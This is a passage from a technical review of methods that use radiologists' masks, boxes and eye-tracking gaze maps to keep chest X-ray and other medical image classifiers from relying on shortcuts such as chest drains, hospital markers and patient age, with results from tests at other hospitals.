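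1. The software copies the X-ray and shuffles all the pixels outside the mask, which breaks up the drain but leaves the lesion intact.
2. The network processes both versions, and the software records its internal values for each, just before the final prediction.
3. The penalty is the distance between the two lists of values.

The penalty is ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, where x is the X-ray, x′ is the scrambled copy and h gives the network's internal values. If one of these values is 5 with the drain and 1 without it, the distance is at least 4. The cross-entropy is still computed on the full X-ray. Viviano and colleagues shuffled the background instead of blacking it out because black areas would change the range of brightness and could become a new cue. For a similar reason, they reshuffled it each time they fed the image to the network.

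A network could reduce ActDiff's penalty without changing its predictions by halving all its internal values, which would halve the penalty, and doubling the weights of its last layer. A second version prevents this by training another network, called a discriminator, to detect from the internal values whether the background was scrambled. The classifier's training then favours internal values that the discriminator cannot tell apart, whatever their size.

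Viviano and colleagues tested these penalties on synthetic images that resemble the two-weight example. The network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, a small box appeared in the bottom left corner of every image with one cross and in the bottom right corner of every image with two. The test images reversed this rule. With standard training the AUROC was 0, so the network had learned only the position of the box. ActDiff solved the task. The penalties from Ross's and Simpson's teams kept the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best possible score. Results on real X-rays from different hospitals are much less clear.

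### Matching a heat map to the region

Most recent penalties use class activation maps or the related Grad-CAM, which have far fewer cells than an X-ray has pixels. In the earlier 2 by 2 heat map, the pleural edge and the drainage tube each had the value 2. If a radiologist's box covers only the cell with the pleural edge, half of the heat lies outside it. A simple penalty is this share:

1 − (heat inside the region) / (total heat)

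The penalty here is 0.5, and training can lower it by reducing the weight of the tube pattern.

Another option is the Dice loss, which is 1 minus the Dice coefficient. The 2026 paper *Cascaded Deep Learning-Based Model for Classification and Segmentation of Plaques* uses it to match activation maps to masks on ultrasound scans of the neck arteries. This loss also penalises a heat map for leaving part of the region empty, which makes sense for masks but not for loose boxes. Suppose a box covers 100 cells, of which 40 contain trapped air. A heat map that covers exactly those 40 cells has a Dice coefficient of 2 × 40/(40 + 100), or 0.57, so its loss is 0.43 even though none of its heat falls outside the box. Training with the Dice loss would push the network to also use the normal lung in the rest of the box.

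Vision transformers need a different kind of heat map. These networks divide the image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. They also keep a summary list for the whole image, which they use for the diagnosis. Attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to the summary, so they form a heat map without any need to calculate gradients.

In 2022, *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* used a small number of object masks to fine-tune trained transformers, penalising relevance in the background. In 2024, Ben Itzhak, Kiryati and colleagues applied the idea to medical scans in *Localization-Guided Supervision for Robust Medical Image Classification by Vision Transformers*. They combined the attention weights with an average of the numbers representing each patch, then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the resulting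 map with a slightly blurred mask.

The experiments used slices of three-dimensional scans, and results were averaged over three runs. Accuracy at detecting brain tumours on MRI rose from 91.2% to 92.8% with λ = 1,000. Accuracy at recognising whether a CT slice contained any liver rose from 84.7% to 92.2% with λ = 250. On the brain scans, masks for a third of the training data gave as much improvement as masks for all of it. The liver result is less relevant to diagnosis, because finding a large organ is a different problem from finding a subtle lesion. The test scans came from the same collections as the training scans, so these gains do not show that the models had stopped using shortcuts.

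The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which map comes first. Ben Itzhak and colleagues measure it from the mask to the heat map. *Hierarchy-Aware and Anatomy-Guided Learning for Lung Ultrasound Video Classification* (2026) measures it from the attention weights to a mask of the pleural line. For example, if an image has four patches and the mask covers the first two, blurring the mask gives a target of 49%, 49%, 1% and 1%.

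| Attention on the four patches | Penalty from mask to attention | Penalty from attention to mask |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.60 | 1.27 |

In the first row, nearly all the attention is on one of the two correct patches. In the second, half of it is on the background. Measuring from the mask penalises the first row more, because the network gives little attention to part of the lesion. Measuring from the attention weights penalises the second row more, so it is better for discouraging the network from using a drain.

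### Marking the shortcut instead of the disease

Annotators can also mark the shortcut itself. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023), in *Unlearning Spurious Correlations in Chest X-ray Classification*, give the general form of this penalty as:

Σ Mᵢ × Hᵢ

Here H is the heat map, and M is now 1 on the shortcut and 0 everywhere else. Marking the tube's cell in the 2 by 2 example gives a penalty of 2. The formula works like the one from Ross and colleagues, where Aᵢ can mark any area that should not matter.

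Penalising a model for using evidence outside a mask of the disease discourages shortcuts there, including ones nobody has noticed, but it also discourages the use of helpful context, such as a shift of the heart caused by a large pneumothorax. An alternative is to mask a known shortcut, such as a chest drain, and penalise the model for using evidence inside that mask. This leaves the helpful context available but does nothing about other shortcuts. It may also be cheaper, because marking a drain takes less expertise than finding a faint pleural line. Data science students have labelled drains for a study of shortcuts.

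Hagos and colleagues studied age as a shortcut. Their public collection has four categories (normal, COVID-19, lung opacity and viral pneumonia), and all its viral pneumonia images come from children aged one to five. The ends of a young child's arm bones look different from an adult's, so a network can recognise this category from the shoulders.

Outlining the shoulders on every image would take a lot of work, so Hagos and colleagues replaced the masks with two examples. From the heat maps of a trained network, they picked a good one, which was concentrated on the lungs and chest, and a bad one, which was concentrated elsewhere. They multiplied each heat map by its X-ray and did the same for every training image. If d₁ is an image's distance from the good example and d₂ is its distance from the bad one, the penalty is:

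max(0, d₁ − d₂ + 1)

An image with distances of 2 and 4 has no penalty, while one with distances of 3 and 3.5 has a penalty of 0.5.

After this training, accuracy on the test images fell from 0.95 to 0.90. The share of the heat maps' hottest 5% of pixels that lay within the lungs rose only from 0.32 to 0.35. Hagos and colleagues suggest that some of the first network's accuracy may have come from the shortcut, or that their two examples were poorly chosen. The test images had the same link between age and disease, so a network that stopped using age would probably score lower. But the heat maps barely improved, which makes the shortcut explanation less convincing. A test on adults with viral pneumonia would have been more informative.

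### Variants from 2026

In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained DenseNet-121 networks with the radiologists' boxes from VinDr-CXR. They handled seven findings separately, each with about 1,000 to 3,000 positive images and an equal number of negative ones. Their penalty is the share of the hottest half of the heat map that lies outside the boxes, and they tried values of λ from 0.25 to 1.

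For fluid around the lung, the penalty lowered the best accuracy by about 1 percentage point. Across all seven findings, the median accuracy hardly changed as the penalty strength λ increased, but the mean fell slightly and results varied more. With a stronger penalty, a larger share of the heat lay inside the boxes, but the heat maps reached fewer of the boxes.

Always counting the hottest half of the heat map works poorly for small findings. If a box covers 10% of the image, at least 80% of that half must lie outside it, whatever the network does. The published formula also turns every cell into 0 or 1, which leaves no gradient for training, so the software presumably uses a smoother version.

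Faruqui and Dubey report that the heat maps matched the boxes better when they calculated the maps from raw scores instead of probabilities. They suggest this is because the gradients of probabilities shrink near 0 and 1. This explanation is doubtful because the shrinkage multiplies the whole heat map by a single number, and their method cancels that effect by rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1. Rounding errors or differences between runs could also have caused the improvement.

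In *Learning from the Right Regions* (October 2026), Faruqui and Dubey trained single networks to detect 14 findings at once. They compared each finding's heat map only with that finding's boxes, because pooling the boxes would let a network use an enlarged heart to detect a pneumothorax without penalty when a patient has both. They trained on 12,000 VinDr-CXR images and tested on 1,500. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 1. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true findings that the network detects, and a perfect score is 1.

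| Network | Share of heat inside the boxes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.14 → 0.63 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.05 → 0.55 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.06 → 0.40 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.10 → 0.57 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

The heat maps changed far more than the diagnoses did. Even a weak penalty (λ = 0.1) produced most of the change, raising EfficientNet's share to 0.55. The changes in F1 are small and come from single runs, so they could be due to chance. Faruqui and Dubey acknowledge that a better match with the boxes does not prove that the networks rely on the marked areas.

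This version counts only cells that are at least half as hot as the hottest one, so a model can still make some use of a shortcut. In the 2 by 2 example, suppose training reduces the weight of the tube pattern from 1 to 0.4. The tube's cell then has a value of 0.8, which is less than half the pleural edge's value of 2, so the penalty drops to zero even though the tube still provides 29% of the score.

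Grad-CAM takes its weights from slopes, so exact training with this penalty has to calculate slopes of slopes, which takes more computing. Faruqui and Dubey did so for EfficientNet but treated the weights as fixed numbers for the other three networks. *Learning To Focus*, published in July 2026, takes the same shortcut in the calculation, but its penalty is much more lenient:

max(0, average heat outside the region − average heat inside it)

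If the lungs fill 30% of an image and the average heat is 0.5 inside them and 0.4 outside, the penalty is zero, although 65% of the total heat lies outside. The penalty is deliberately lenient, partly to keep useful context and partly because the regions are rough. Medical SAM3, a segmentation foundation model, draws the regions from a text prompt such as "lungs", with no expert involved. The network trains without the penalty for five passes through the data, and the penalty's weight, λ, then rises to 0.1 over the next five.

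On images from ChestX-ray8, excluding those labelled "No Finding", accuracy rose from 80.6% to 88.3% with a ResNet, from 85.7% to 87.8% with an EfficientNet and from 77.9% to 86.3% with a DenseNet. On a collection of children's X-rays, the gains for pneumonia were between 1.1 and 2.3 percentage points. The paper also reports results for different values of λ on breast ultrasound images, where accuracy was 86.7% without the penalty and between 85.7% and 87.8% with it. These percentages correspond to 84, 85 or 86 correct answers out of 98, so they are little evidence about the best value of λ.

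A penalty based on a lung mask can only discourage a network from using cues outside the lungs, such as side markers and shoulders. The network can still use a chest drain, because much of the drain lies over the lung.

*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses lung masks for its penalty. A discriminator receives either a real mask or a heat map from the classifier and estimates the probability that its input is a real mask. If this probability is q for a heat map, the classifier's penalty is −ln(q), so training pushes the heat maps to look more like masks. However, the discriminator never receives the X-ray, so it can judge only whether a heat map looks like lungs in general, not whether it matches the patient's own lungs. That may be good enough for lungs, which are in roughly the same place in everyone, but it would not work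 well for a pneumothorax, which can be on either side.

With λ = 0.5, the F1 of a DenseNet-121 rose from 0.898 to 0.926, and the share of heat outside the lungs fell from 0.325 to 0.270. Two other standard networks improved by similar amounts. In some of the images that the DenseNet still got wrong, its heat map had become too narrow and missed important parts of the lung.

These results come from the same public collection that Hagos and colleagues used, in which every patient with viral pneumonia is a young child. A lung mask might make a network rely less on the shoulder bones, but a child's lungs also differ from an adult's in size and shape. Batchuluun and colleagues expanded the viral pneumonia category from 1,345 images to 5,000 by adding edited copies before dividing the images into training and test sets. Versions of the same X-ray could therefore appear in both sets, which probably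 inflated the scores with and without the penalty.

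## Whether restricting models to marked regions helps at new hospitals

Two studies in 2021 and 2022 used explanation penalties to test whether classifiers perform better at new hospitals when they ignore everything outside the radiologist's mark. They found modest benefits in some conditions and harm in others, while studies that trained networks to predict boxes or masks found large gains. The rationale for the restriction is that the classifier cannot use side markers or shoulders, so it should perform better at a hospital where those cues have changed.

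### When a shortcut reverses

In the 2021 version of their study, Viviano and colleagues tested ActDiff and four other methods on X-rays with a shortcut they controlled. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from PadChest and the NIH. In the training set, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH. The test set reversed these shares. In every set, half the images came from each hospital and half showed an enlarged heart.

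A network that recognised only the hospital would have an AUROC of just 0.10 on this test. It would score PadChest images higher, but only 10% of the diseased test images come from PadChest, compared with 90% of the healthy ones. If each diseased image were paired with each healthy one, the diseased image would score higher in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs and tie in 18%, and ties count as half.

The other task was detecting pneumonia in the RSNA images, and the shortcut was the view (front to back or back to front). In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and in the test set 90% had the other. The view is a realistic shortcut. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a well-documented source of differences between datasets and uses only one view when comparing four hospitals' collections.

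The pneumonia masks were the radiologists' boxes. The heart mask was simply a circle that cut off the edges of the image, where earlier networks had picked up on patients' shoulders. The table gives the AUROC of a small network, ResNet-18, averaged over ten training runs. "No link" means the disease was equally common in both hospitals or both views. "Scrambled images only" means the network trained only on X-rays with a shuffled background and was first given intact ones in the test.

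| Training | Heart, reversed link | Heart, no link | Pneumonia, reversed link | Pneumonia, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Scrambled images only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| ActDiff's discriminator version | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

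The link between hospital and disease lowered standard training's score for detecting enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.70. The best method recovered less than a third of this loss, and its results varied a lot between runs. A circular mask probably could not do much better, because Zech and colleagues had found that the differences between hospitals extend across the whole image.

On pneumonia, standard training scored 0.20, not far above the 0.10 that a network would get by recognising only the view. ActDiff raised this to 0.68. GradMask scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Right for the Right Reasons hardly changed the score, but the automated search for settings had chosen the smallest λ allowed, so the method's penalty had almost no weight.

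Without a link, the masks had little to correct, and several methods made detection worse. ActDiff lowered the AUROC by 0.30 for enlarged hearts and 0.16 for pneumonia. Training on scrambled images reduced pneumonia detection to chance. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons made almost no difference.

The penalty may not account for all of ActDiff's large improvement on pneumonia. Viviano and colleagues repeated the search for settings, this time allowing much smaller values of λ, and the search selected a λ of about one trillionth. ActDiff still scored 0.71 with the reversed link. A penalty with so little weight can hardly have changed the network, so something else in the training probably accounts for much of the difference from 0.20. One candidate is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights and was nearly 600 times lower than in standard training.

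The researchers had also chosen each method's settings on validation images with the reversed link, which a developer unaware of the shortcut would not have. They ran a second version in which the validation images had the same link as the training images, and fixed λ at 1. On pneumonia, ActDiff then scored 0.83 on the validation images but 0.33 on the test images, slightly below the 0.37 of standard training. GradMask still helped with enlarged hearts (0.74 compared with 0.64), as did scrambled images (0.78). Viviano and colleagues recommend choosing λ on images from a different setting, such as another hospital, which they note a developer can do without knowing the shortcut.

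### Better heat maps without better predictions

If reliance on the wrong regions causes the errors, methods that move a network's heat map towards the mask should also improve its predictions. To test this, Viviano and colleagues selected the hottest pixels in each heat map, as many as the mask contained, and calculated their IoU with the mask.

For enlarged hearts with the reversed link, GradMask and ActDiff improved both AUROC and IoU, with IoU rising from 0.40 to 0.57 and 0.62, respectively. But the network trained on scrambled images had the highest AUROC and an IoU of only 0.38. On pneumonia, ActDiff had the best AUROC but a lower IoU than standard training (0.08 versus 0.10). GradMask had the best IoU, 0.17, but could not distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it.

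The network trained on scrambled images shows how this can happen. It could not have learned to associate shoulders with the disease, so it did not use them as a shortcut. But the filters it learned from the lungs and heart could still respond to similar shapes elsewhere in an intact X-ray, and those responses appeared in the heat map.

A much larger study of ordinary classifiers supports the doubt about heat maps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH images and tested it at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each heat map was concentrated on the chest and whether this separated correct positive predictions from false alarms. On a scale where 0.5 means no information, the measure scored 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. Once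 they accounted for the network's confidence, positive predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi. The study did not train any network with masks, so it did not test whether penalties work, but it suggests that a developer should not judge a penalty by how well the heat maps fit the anatomy.

### Four shifted test sets for pneumothorax

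The heart experiment was not an external test, because both hospitals supplied training images. Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022) ran an external test for pneumothorax in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*. Their training images came from the SIIM-ACR collection, which the NIH supplied. They used 1,170 images for training and validation and held out 4,607 for testing.

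They then put together four more test sets of 4,607 images each, with the same share of pneumothorax cases:

- X-rays from a hospital in Boston
- X-rays from Stanford, with an average patient age of 54
- X-rays of much older Stanford patients, with an average age of 90
- other NIH X-rays, with an average patient age of 71, compared with 51 in the original collection

Three of the four sets therefore come from a new hospital, and the fourth changes only the patients' age.

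The researchers tested ActDiff and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR in the table) with the radiologists' masks of the pneumothorax (lesion masks in the table) and with two wider masks, described below. The table gives AUROC averaged over ten training runs of a ResNet-50.

| Method | Mask | Original source | Boston | Stanford | Stanford, older | NIH, older | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
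| Standard | none | 0.835 | 0.775 | 0.807 | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.764 |
| ActDiff | lesion | 0.786 | 0.687 | 0.716 | 0.681 | 0.698 | 0.696 |
| ActDiff | enlarged lesion | 0.796 | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.686 | 0.711 | 0.717 |
| ActDiff | lung periphery | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.802 | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.759 |
| RRR | lesion | 0.835 | 0.766 | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| RRR | lung periphery | 0.832 | 0.776 | 0.811 | 0.730 | 0.728 | 0.761 |

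With lesion masks, ActDiff and Right for the Right Reasons both did worse than standard training on all four shifted sets. Parmar and colleagues report average losses of 6.85 AUROC points (on a 0 to 100 scale) for ActDiff and 1.53 for Right for the Right Reasons. Their table gives 1.28 for the latter, but the difference does not affect the conclusion.

The team suspected that the lesion masks excluded useful parts of the image. To find out which, they averaged recordings of where an expert had looked while reading the training images. The expert looked at most of the lung area except the centre, and most often at the top. A radiologist then confirmed that the periphery of the lungs, the band along their outer edge, matters most for pneumothorax. Averaging the lesion masks gave a similar result, since most of the trapped air lay in this band. The team therefore marked the periphery of both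 lungs on every positive training image.

With these masks, ActDiff recovered 6.3 of the 6.85 points it had lost, and Right for the Right Reasons recovered 1.0 of its 1.28. Simply enlarging the lesion masks recovered only about 2 points for ActDiff. But neither method consistently beat standard training.

Parmar and colleagues then used 8,540 images from the same collection for training and validation, over seven times as many as before, and averaged the results over three runs. The next table compares average AUROC on the four shifted sets. The lesion-mask figures for the larger training set are calculated from the differences that the researchers report.

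| Method | Mask | 1,170 images | 8,540 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.764 | 0.775 |
| ActDiff | lesion | 0.696 | 0.775 |
| ActDiff | lung periphery | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| RRR | lesion | 0.751 | 0.774 |
| RRR | lung periphery | 0.761 | 0.787 |

With the larger set, the wider periphery masks slightly beat standard training, by 1.35 points on average across the two methods. The paper describes lesion masks as still worse than standard training, but by its figures the two perform about equally, so the extra images removed nearly all of the harm from lesion masks.

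In Boston, the gain was 2.9 points for ActDiff and 2.1 for Right for the Right Reasons, but on the younger Stanford patients it was only 0.1 and 0.3. On new images from the original source, the two methods scored 2.3 and 1.0 points lower than standard training. A loss at the original source and gains elsewhere would be expected if the penalties had weakened a shortcut that worked only at that source, but these results do not prove that they did.

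The comparison with standard training is also confounded by training length, because the networks with penalties went through the training images 100 times and the standard network went through them 15 times. With only about a thousand images, the extra passes could have helped or hurt performance. Training length was the same for all the masks, so the advantage of the periphery masks over the lesion masks is better established.

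### Evidence outside the lesion

These results suggest that a tight mask can remove evidence that a network should use. A network has to recognise healthy patients as well as sick ones, and a healthy X-ray has no lesion to mark. To rule out a pneumothorax, a reader has to check the whole edge of both lungs. Even when air is trapped, the surrounding lung helps distinguish the pleural line from a skin fold.

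Hong, Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this point in *From Attribution to Action* (2026). The best possible model that uses only part of the relevant evidence cannot have a lower expected error than the best possible model that uses all of it. If the missing part adds any information, the restricted model's expected error is higher.

As a made-up example, suppose that a model can narrow a patient's probability of pneumothorax to 30% or 70% from the marked area alone, and to 10% or 90% from both lungs. If the model predicts the true probability p, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 with the marked area and 0.09 with both lungs.

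That theorem concerns patients like those in the training set. Hong and colleagues also show that a model insensitive to the background changes its predictions less when only the background changes. A tight mask therefore helps at a new hospital if the evidence it excludes is unreliable there, and hurts if that evidence is still reliable. Their experiments used ordinary photographs, so we can't tell from them whether the benefit or the harm is larger in medical images.

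Two studies of chest X-rays and skin photographs went further and deleted the background. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, used a segmentation foundation model to outline the lungs on 10,486 NIH images. They expanded the outlines by either 15 pixels (the tight mask) or 50 (the loose mask), removed everything outside, and trained networks to detect five findings, including masses and pneumonia. The tight mask consistently made detection worse. The loose mask partly restored it, and with a ResNet-50 it roughly matched the original images while improving the recognition of normal X-rays. The researchers attribute this to the tissue that the loose mask kept around the lungs.

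*Learning To Focus* reports a similar comparison for skin lesions. Blacking out everything except the region a foundation model selected lowered accuracy for all three networks tested, from 84.0% to 76.9% in the worst case. Some of this loss may come from poor outlines, which occurred on images with hair or ruler marks. On chest X-rays with lung masks, blacking out the background did not lower accuracy, and one network improved from 77.9% to 84.8%. Both studies tested on images from the collections they had trained on, where a shortcut in the background would still have worked.

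The same problem complicates the pneumothorax results. A chest drain enters through the chest wall, so part of it lies within the periphery mask, and drains accompany pneumothorax at new hospitals too. At a hospital with the same mix of patients as the earlier set of 1,000, the model that detects only drains would score 0.875. A model that uses only the pleural line and scores 0.80 in every group of patients would appear worse, although robust AUROC would rank it higher.

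Parmar and colleagues did not measure robust AUROC, so it is unclear how much of the wider masks' benefit came from healthy lung tissue and how much from drains that the lesion masks excluded.

### Why other studies found larger gains

Khaled Saab worked on both the penalty experiments and the study in which training a network to predict masks raised robust AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.46 to 0.82. Both appeared in 2022 and used SIIM-ACR images, so differences in disease or in the source of training data do not explain their conflicting results.

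The choice of test is part of the explanation. A network scores higher on robust AUROC if it ignores the drain, but at a new hospital a drain is usually still a correct sign of pneumothorax. The box-trained detector that Luo and colleagues tested at new hospitals in 2021 gained only 2 and 3 points for pneumothorax, not far above the 1.35 points from periphery masks. Its large gains were for fractures, nodules and masses, which the penalty experiments did not cover.

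Viviano and colleagues tested this explanation fairly directly by using the same methods with a reversed link and with no link. On pneumonia, ActDiff gained 0.48 when the link was reversed and lost 0.16 when there was no link. The doubts about λ make it unclear how much the penalty contributed to either figure, but the pattern also holds for their discriminator and for training on scrambled images. Methods that use masks helped most when the shortcut was strong and misleading.

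How training uses the mask probably matters too. A segmentation network learns to predict the mask but can use evidence from anywhere in the image, whereas ActDiff penalises any influence of the background. An exact mask can therefore be ideal as a target but too narrow as a limit on evidence. This would explain why exact masks beat boxes when networks had to predict them, while wide masks beat exact ones when used in a penalty.

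None of these studies tested that explanation directly. A direct test would train one network to predict the masks and another with an explanation penalty, using the same images and basic design, then compare their robust AUROC and their performance at a new hospital. The closest evidence is a 2023 study by Hooper and colleagues, which compared segmentation with joint prediction of labels and masks but did not include an explanation penalty or measure robust AUROC.

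Parmar and colleagues tested the extent of the mask directly by changing the mask while keeping the method and the training images the same. Their experiment does not fully separate the effect of size from that of position, because the periphery masks were larger than the lesion masks and also covered both lungs, including the healthy one.

Sample size also made a large difference to ActDiff in a direct test. But marked regions can still help when the sample is small. With only 600 images, the mask-trained network of Saab and colleagues did much better than the label-trained one. Small samples may be a particular problem for penalties, because the network must learn the diagnosis from few examples while giving up some of the evidence for it.

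### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Recent trials add little to this evidence, mainly because few test models at another hospital. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) studied saliency-guided training, which penalizes differences between a network's heat map and a map of the areas people marked as important. The usual version uses only the heat map for the correct answer, but they also used the heat map for the wrong answer, for example by training it to cover the areas people had not marked.

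The researchers trained the networks on 1,828 chest X-rays and tested them on 165,305 others from the same source. The usual version had an AUROC of 0.866, and the three new versions had AUROCs between 0.855 and 0.857. The new versions were better at detecting artificial faces from unfamiliar image generators, with AUROC rising from 0.602 to as much as 0.651. The chest X-ray results do not show whether human guidance helps, because every network in the comparison received it.

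*Learning To Focus* tests networks on chest X-rays that were artificially altered by changing the brightness and contrast, blurring the images and adding noise. Networks trained with the penalty kept more of their accuracy than networks trained without it, especially on blurred images. Blur and noise can differ between scanners, but the test does not cover the different patients, views and ways of labelling disease at a new hospital.

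*Organ-Aware Attention Improves CT Triage and Classification* (2026), which restricts a network's attention to organ masks on CT scans, does include scans from an outside collection. The best network without these masks had an AUROC of 0.857 on chest scans from the training source and 0.765 on the outside scans, which left much room for improvement. According to the paper, organ masks helped on chest scans only for particular findings, notably hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm. Organ masks cover a much wider area than a radiologist's outline of a lesion, so they are closer to the periphery masks of 2022.

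The tests in Stanford and Hanoi by Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a model's AUROC at a new hospital depends partly on the quality of that hospital's labels, which is a further problem with judging any of these methods by AUROC. Their DenseNet-121's average AUROC on the same eight findings fell slightly, from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi the average rose, probably because the labels there came from five radiologists instead of from reports.

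The thresholds for calling a finding positive transferred much less well. For fluid in the lungs, the network found 42% of cases at the NIH but under 1% at Stanford. Its AUROC for this finding at Stanford was still above 0.82, so it ranked patients reasonably well, but almost all of its scores had fallen below the threshold. The penalty experiments of 2021 and 2022 report only AUROC for diagnosis, so they don't show whether masks would prevent this failure.

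## Radiologists' eye movements as a training signal

An eye tracker can show where the evidence in a scan lies by recording where radiologists look as they read it in the usual way. This takes less of their time than drawing boxes on the scan, but the recordings also include the times they look at healthy tissue and chest drains.

### From eye positions to a gaze map

The eye tracker often sits below the screen and estimates, many times a second, where on the image the radiologist is looking. Each sample consists of two coordinates and a time. Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* that the eyes hold still on one spot to take in detail (a fixation), then jump to another (a saccade). The scanpath is the full sequence of fixations and saccades.

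Software distinguishes fixations from saccades mainly by how far the gaze moves between samples. Suppose a tracker takes 60 samples a second. The gaze stays within a few pixels at the top of the left lung for 30 samples, moves across the image over the next two, and rests on a chest drain for 15. The software records fixations of 0.5 and 0.25 seconds and discards the two samples in between.

A fixed limit on gaze speed does not suit every radiologist, because they have different habits and sit at different distances from the screen. In *Follow My Eye*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) instead examined how far the gaze moved at each step within 0.67-second stretches of a recording. Their radiologists were grading arthritis on knee X-rays. A healthy knee has no lesion to focus on, so the team assumed that recordings of healthy knees contained only searching, and used them to decide which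 stretches of the other recordings to discard. This raised the average IoU between the gaze maps and hand-drawn boxes from 0.32 to 0.40.

A gaze map adds up one blurred spot per fixation:

G(z) = d₁K(z − z₁) + d₂K(z − z₂) + …

Here z is a point on the image, z₁ is the position of the first fixation, d₁ is its duration, and K is a bell-shaped spot of height 1. In the example, the map peaks at 0.5 on the left lung and at 0.25 on the drain. Wang and colleagues used spots with a standard deviation of about 30 pixels on an 800-pixel image. One degree of the visual field covers about 28 pixels at their viewing distance of 50 centimetres, so the map cannot separate a thin pleural line from the lung beside it.

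The map also leaves out the order of the fixations, so a radiologist who looked at the drain first would produce the same map but a different scanpath.

### EGD-CXR and REFLACX

Most eye-tracking work on chest X-rays uses two public datasets, EGD-CXR (2021) and REFLACX (2022), in which radiologists dictated their findings while a tracker followed their eyes. *Eyes on the Image* (Riju, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes both. EGD-CXR has one radiologist's gaze and transcripts, with software-generated boxes for 17 regions of the chest. REFLACX has fixations, dictated descriptions and ellipses that radiologists drew around lesions. A combined version has 3,689 X-rays, with 2,616 from REFLACX and the rest, roughly 1,100, from EGD-CXR.

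*Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that five radiologists made the 3,032 recordings in REFLACX. Up to five of them read each of 109 X-rays, and only one read each of the other 2,507.

Lee, Jing and colleagues also measured how closely the readers' gaze agreed on 41 X-rays that all five had read. Everyone looked longest at the lungs and heart, and for pneumothorax they concentrated on the top and edges of the lungs. The average correlation between two readers' gaze positions was 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, so one reader's positions account for only about a third of the variation in another's.

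A second measure, the cosine similarity between smoothed maps of where each radiologist looked, averaged more than 0.90. This is weak evidence of close agreement, because all radiologists look at the lungs. If one reader spends 4 seconds on each lung and 2 on the drain, and another spends 4 seconds on each lung and 2 on the heart, the cosine similarity of their times is 32/36, or 0.89, even though they look at nothing in common besides the lungs.

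### Why gaze is cheaper and noisier than drawing

Wang and colleagues timed the same two radiologists reading knee X-rays with an eye tracker on and drawing boxes on them. Reading took between 31% and 60% less time than drawing boxes, depending on the severity of the arthritis. The difference was largest for the most severe cases, which sometimes needed several boxes. A hospital that recorded gaze during routine work would add almost no reading time, but it would have to buy trackers, calibrate them for each radiologist and keep viewing conditions steady.

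A gaze map is noisier than a box because it also includes the search that came before the diagnosis. When a radiologist checks both lungs to rule out a pneumothorax, the map records all of that checking. Radiologists also compare the two sides of the body, so the healthy side can be as bright on the map as the diseased one. In one example from Lee, Jing and colleagues, the readers looked at a hazy area at the base of the left lung and then at the same place on the right.

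Chest drains are a particular problem because radiologists also report on support devices. They look at the drain, so a network that learns to follow their gaze may learn to treat the drain as important.

Wu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *GazeXPErT* that an expert can look straight at a target and fail to perceive it, so even a long look does not prove that a radiologist saw anything. Their dataset covers 346 scans that combine CT with PET, which shows tissue that takes up a radioactive sugar. They count a lesion as recognised only when the reader presses a key to select it and then accepts or rejects a proposed box. The key presses make the recordings more trustworthy but require some of the effort that gaze was supposed to save. In an early test, a segmentation network had a Dice coefficient of 0.68 with gaze and 0.60 without it.

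### Linking gaze to one finding

A radiologist may report several findings in one reading, and the gaze map mixes them together. Lee, Go and colleagues (2026) studied how to separate them in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*. They could check their results against REFLACX, in which radiologists had also drawn an ellipse around each finding.

Their basic method gives every fixation a weight for the finding in question, without looking at the X-ray itself.

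1. A keyword search finds the sentence in which the radiologist mentioned the finding.
2. The software keeps fixations from shortly before the sentence until its end, because people tend to look at a thing before they name it.
3. It multiplies each fixation's duration by how often the finding occurs at that spot, which it estimates from ellipses on other patients' X-rays.
4. If the sentence contains "left" but not "right", it drops fixations on the right side, and it treats "upper" and "lower" in the same way.

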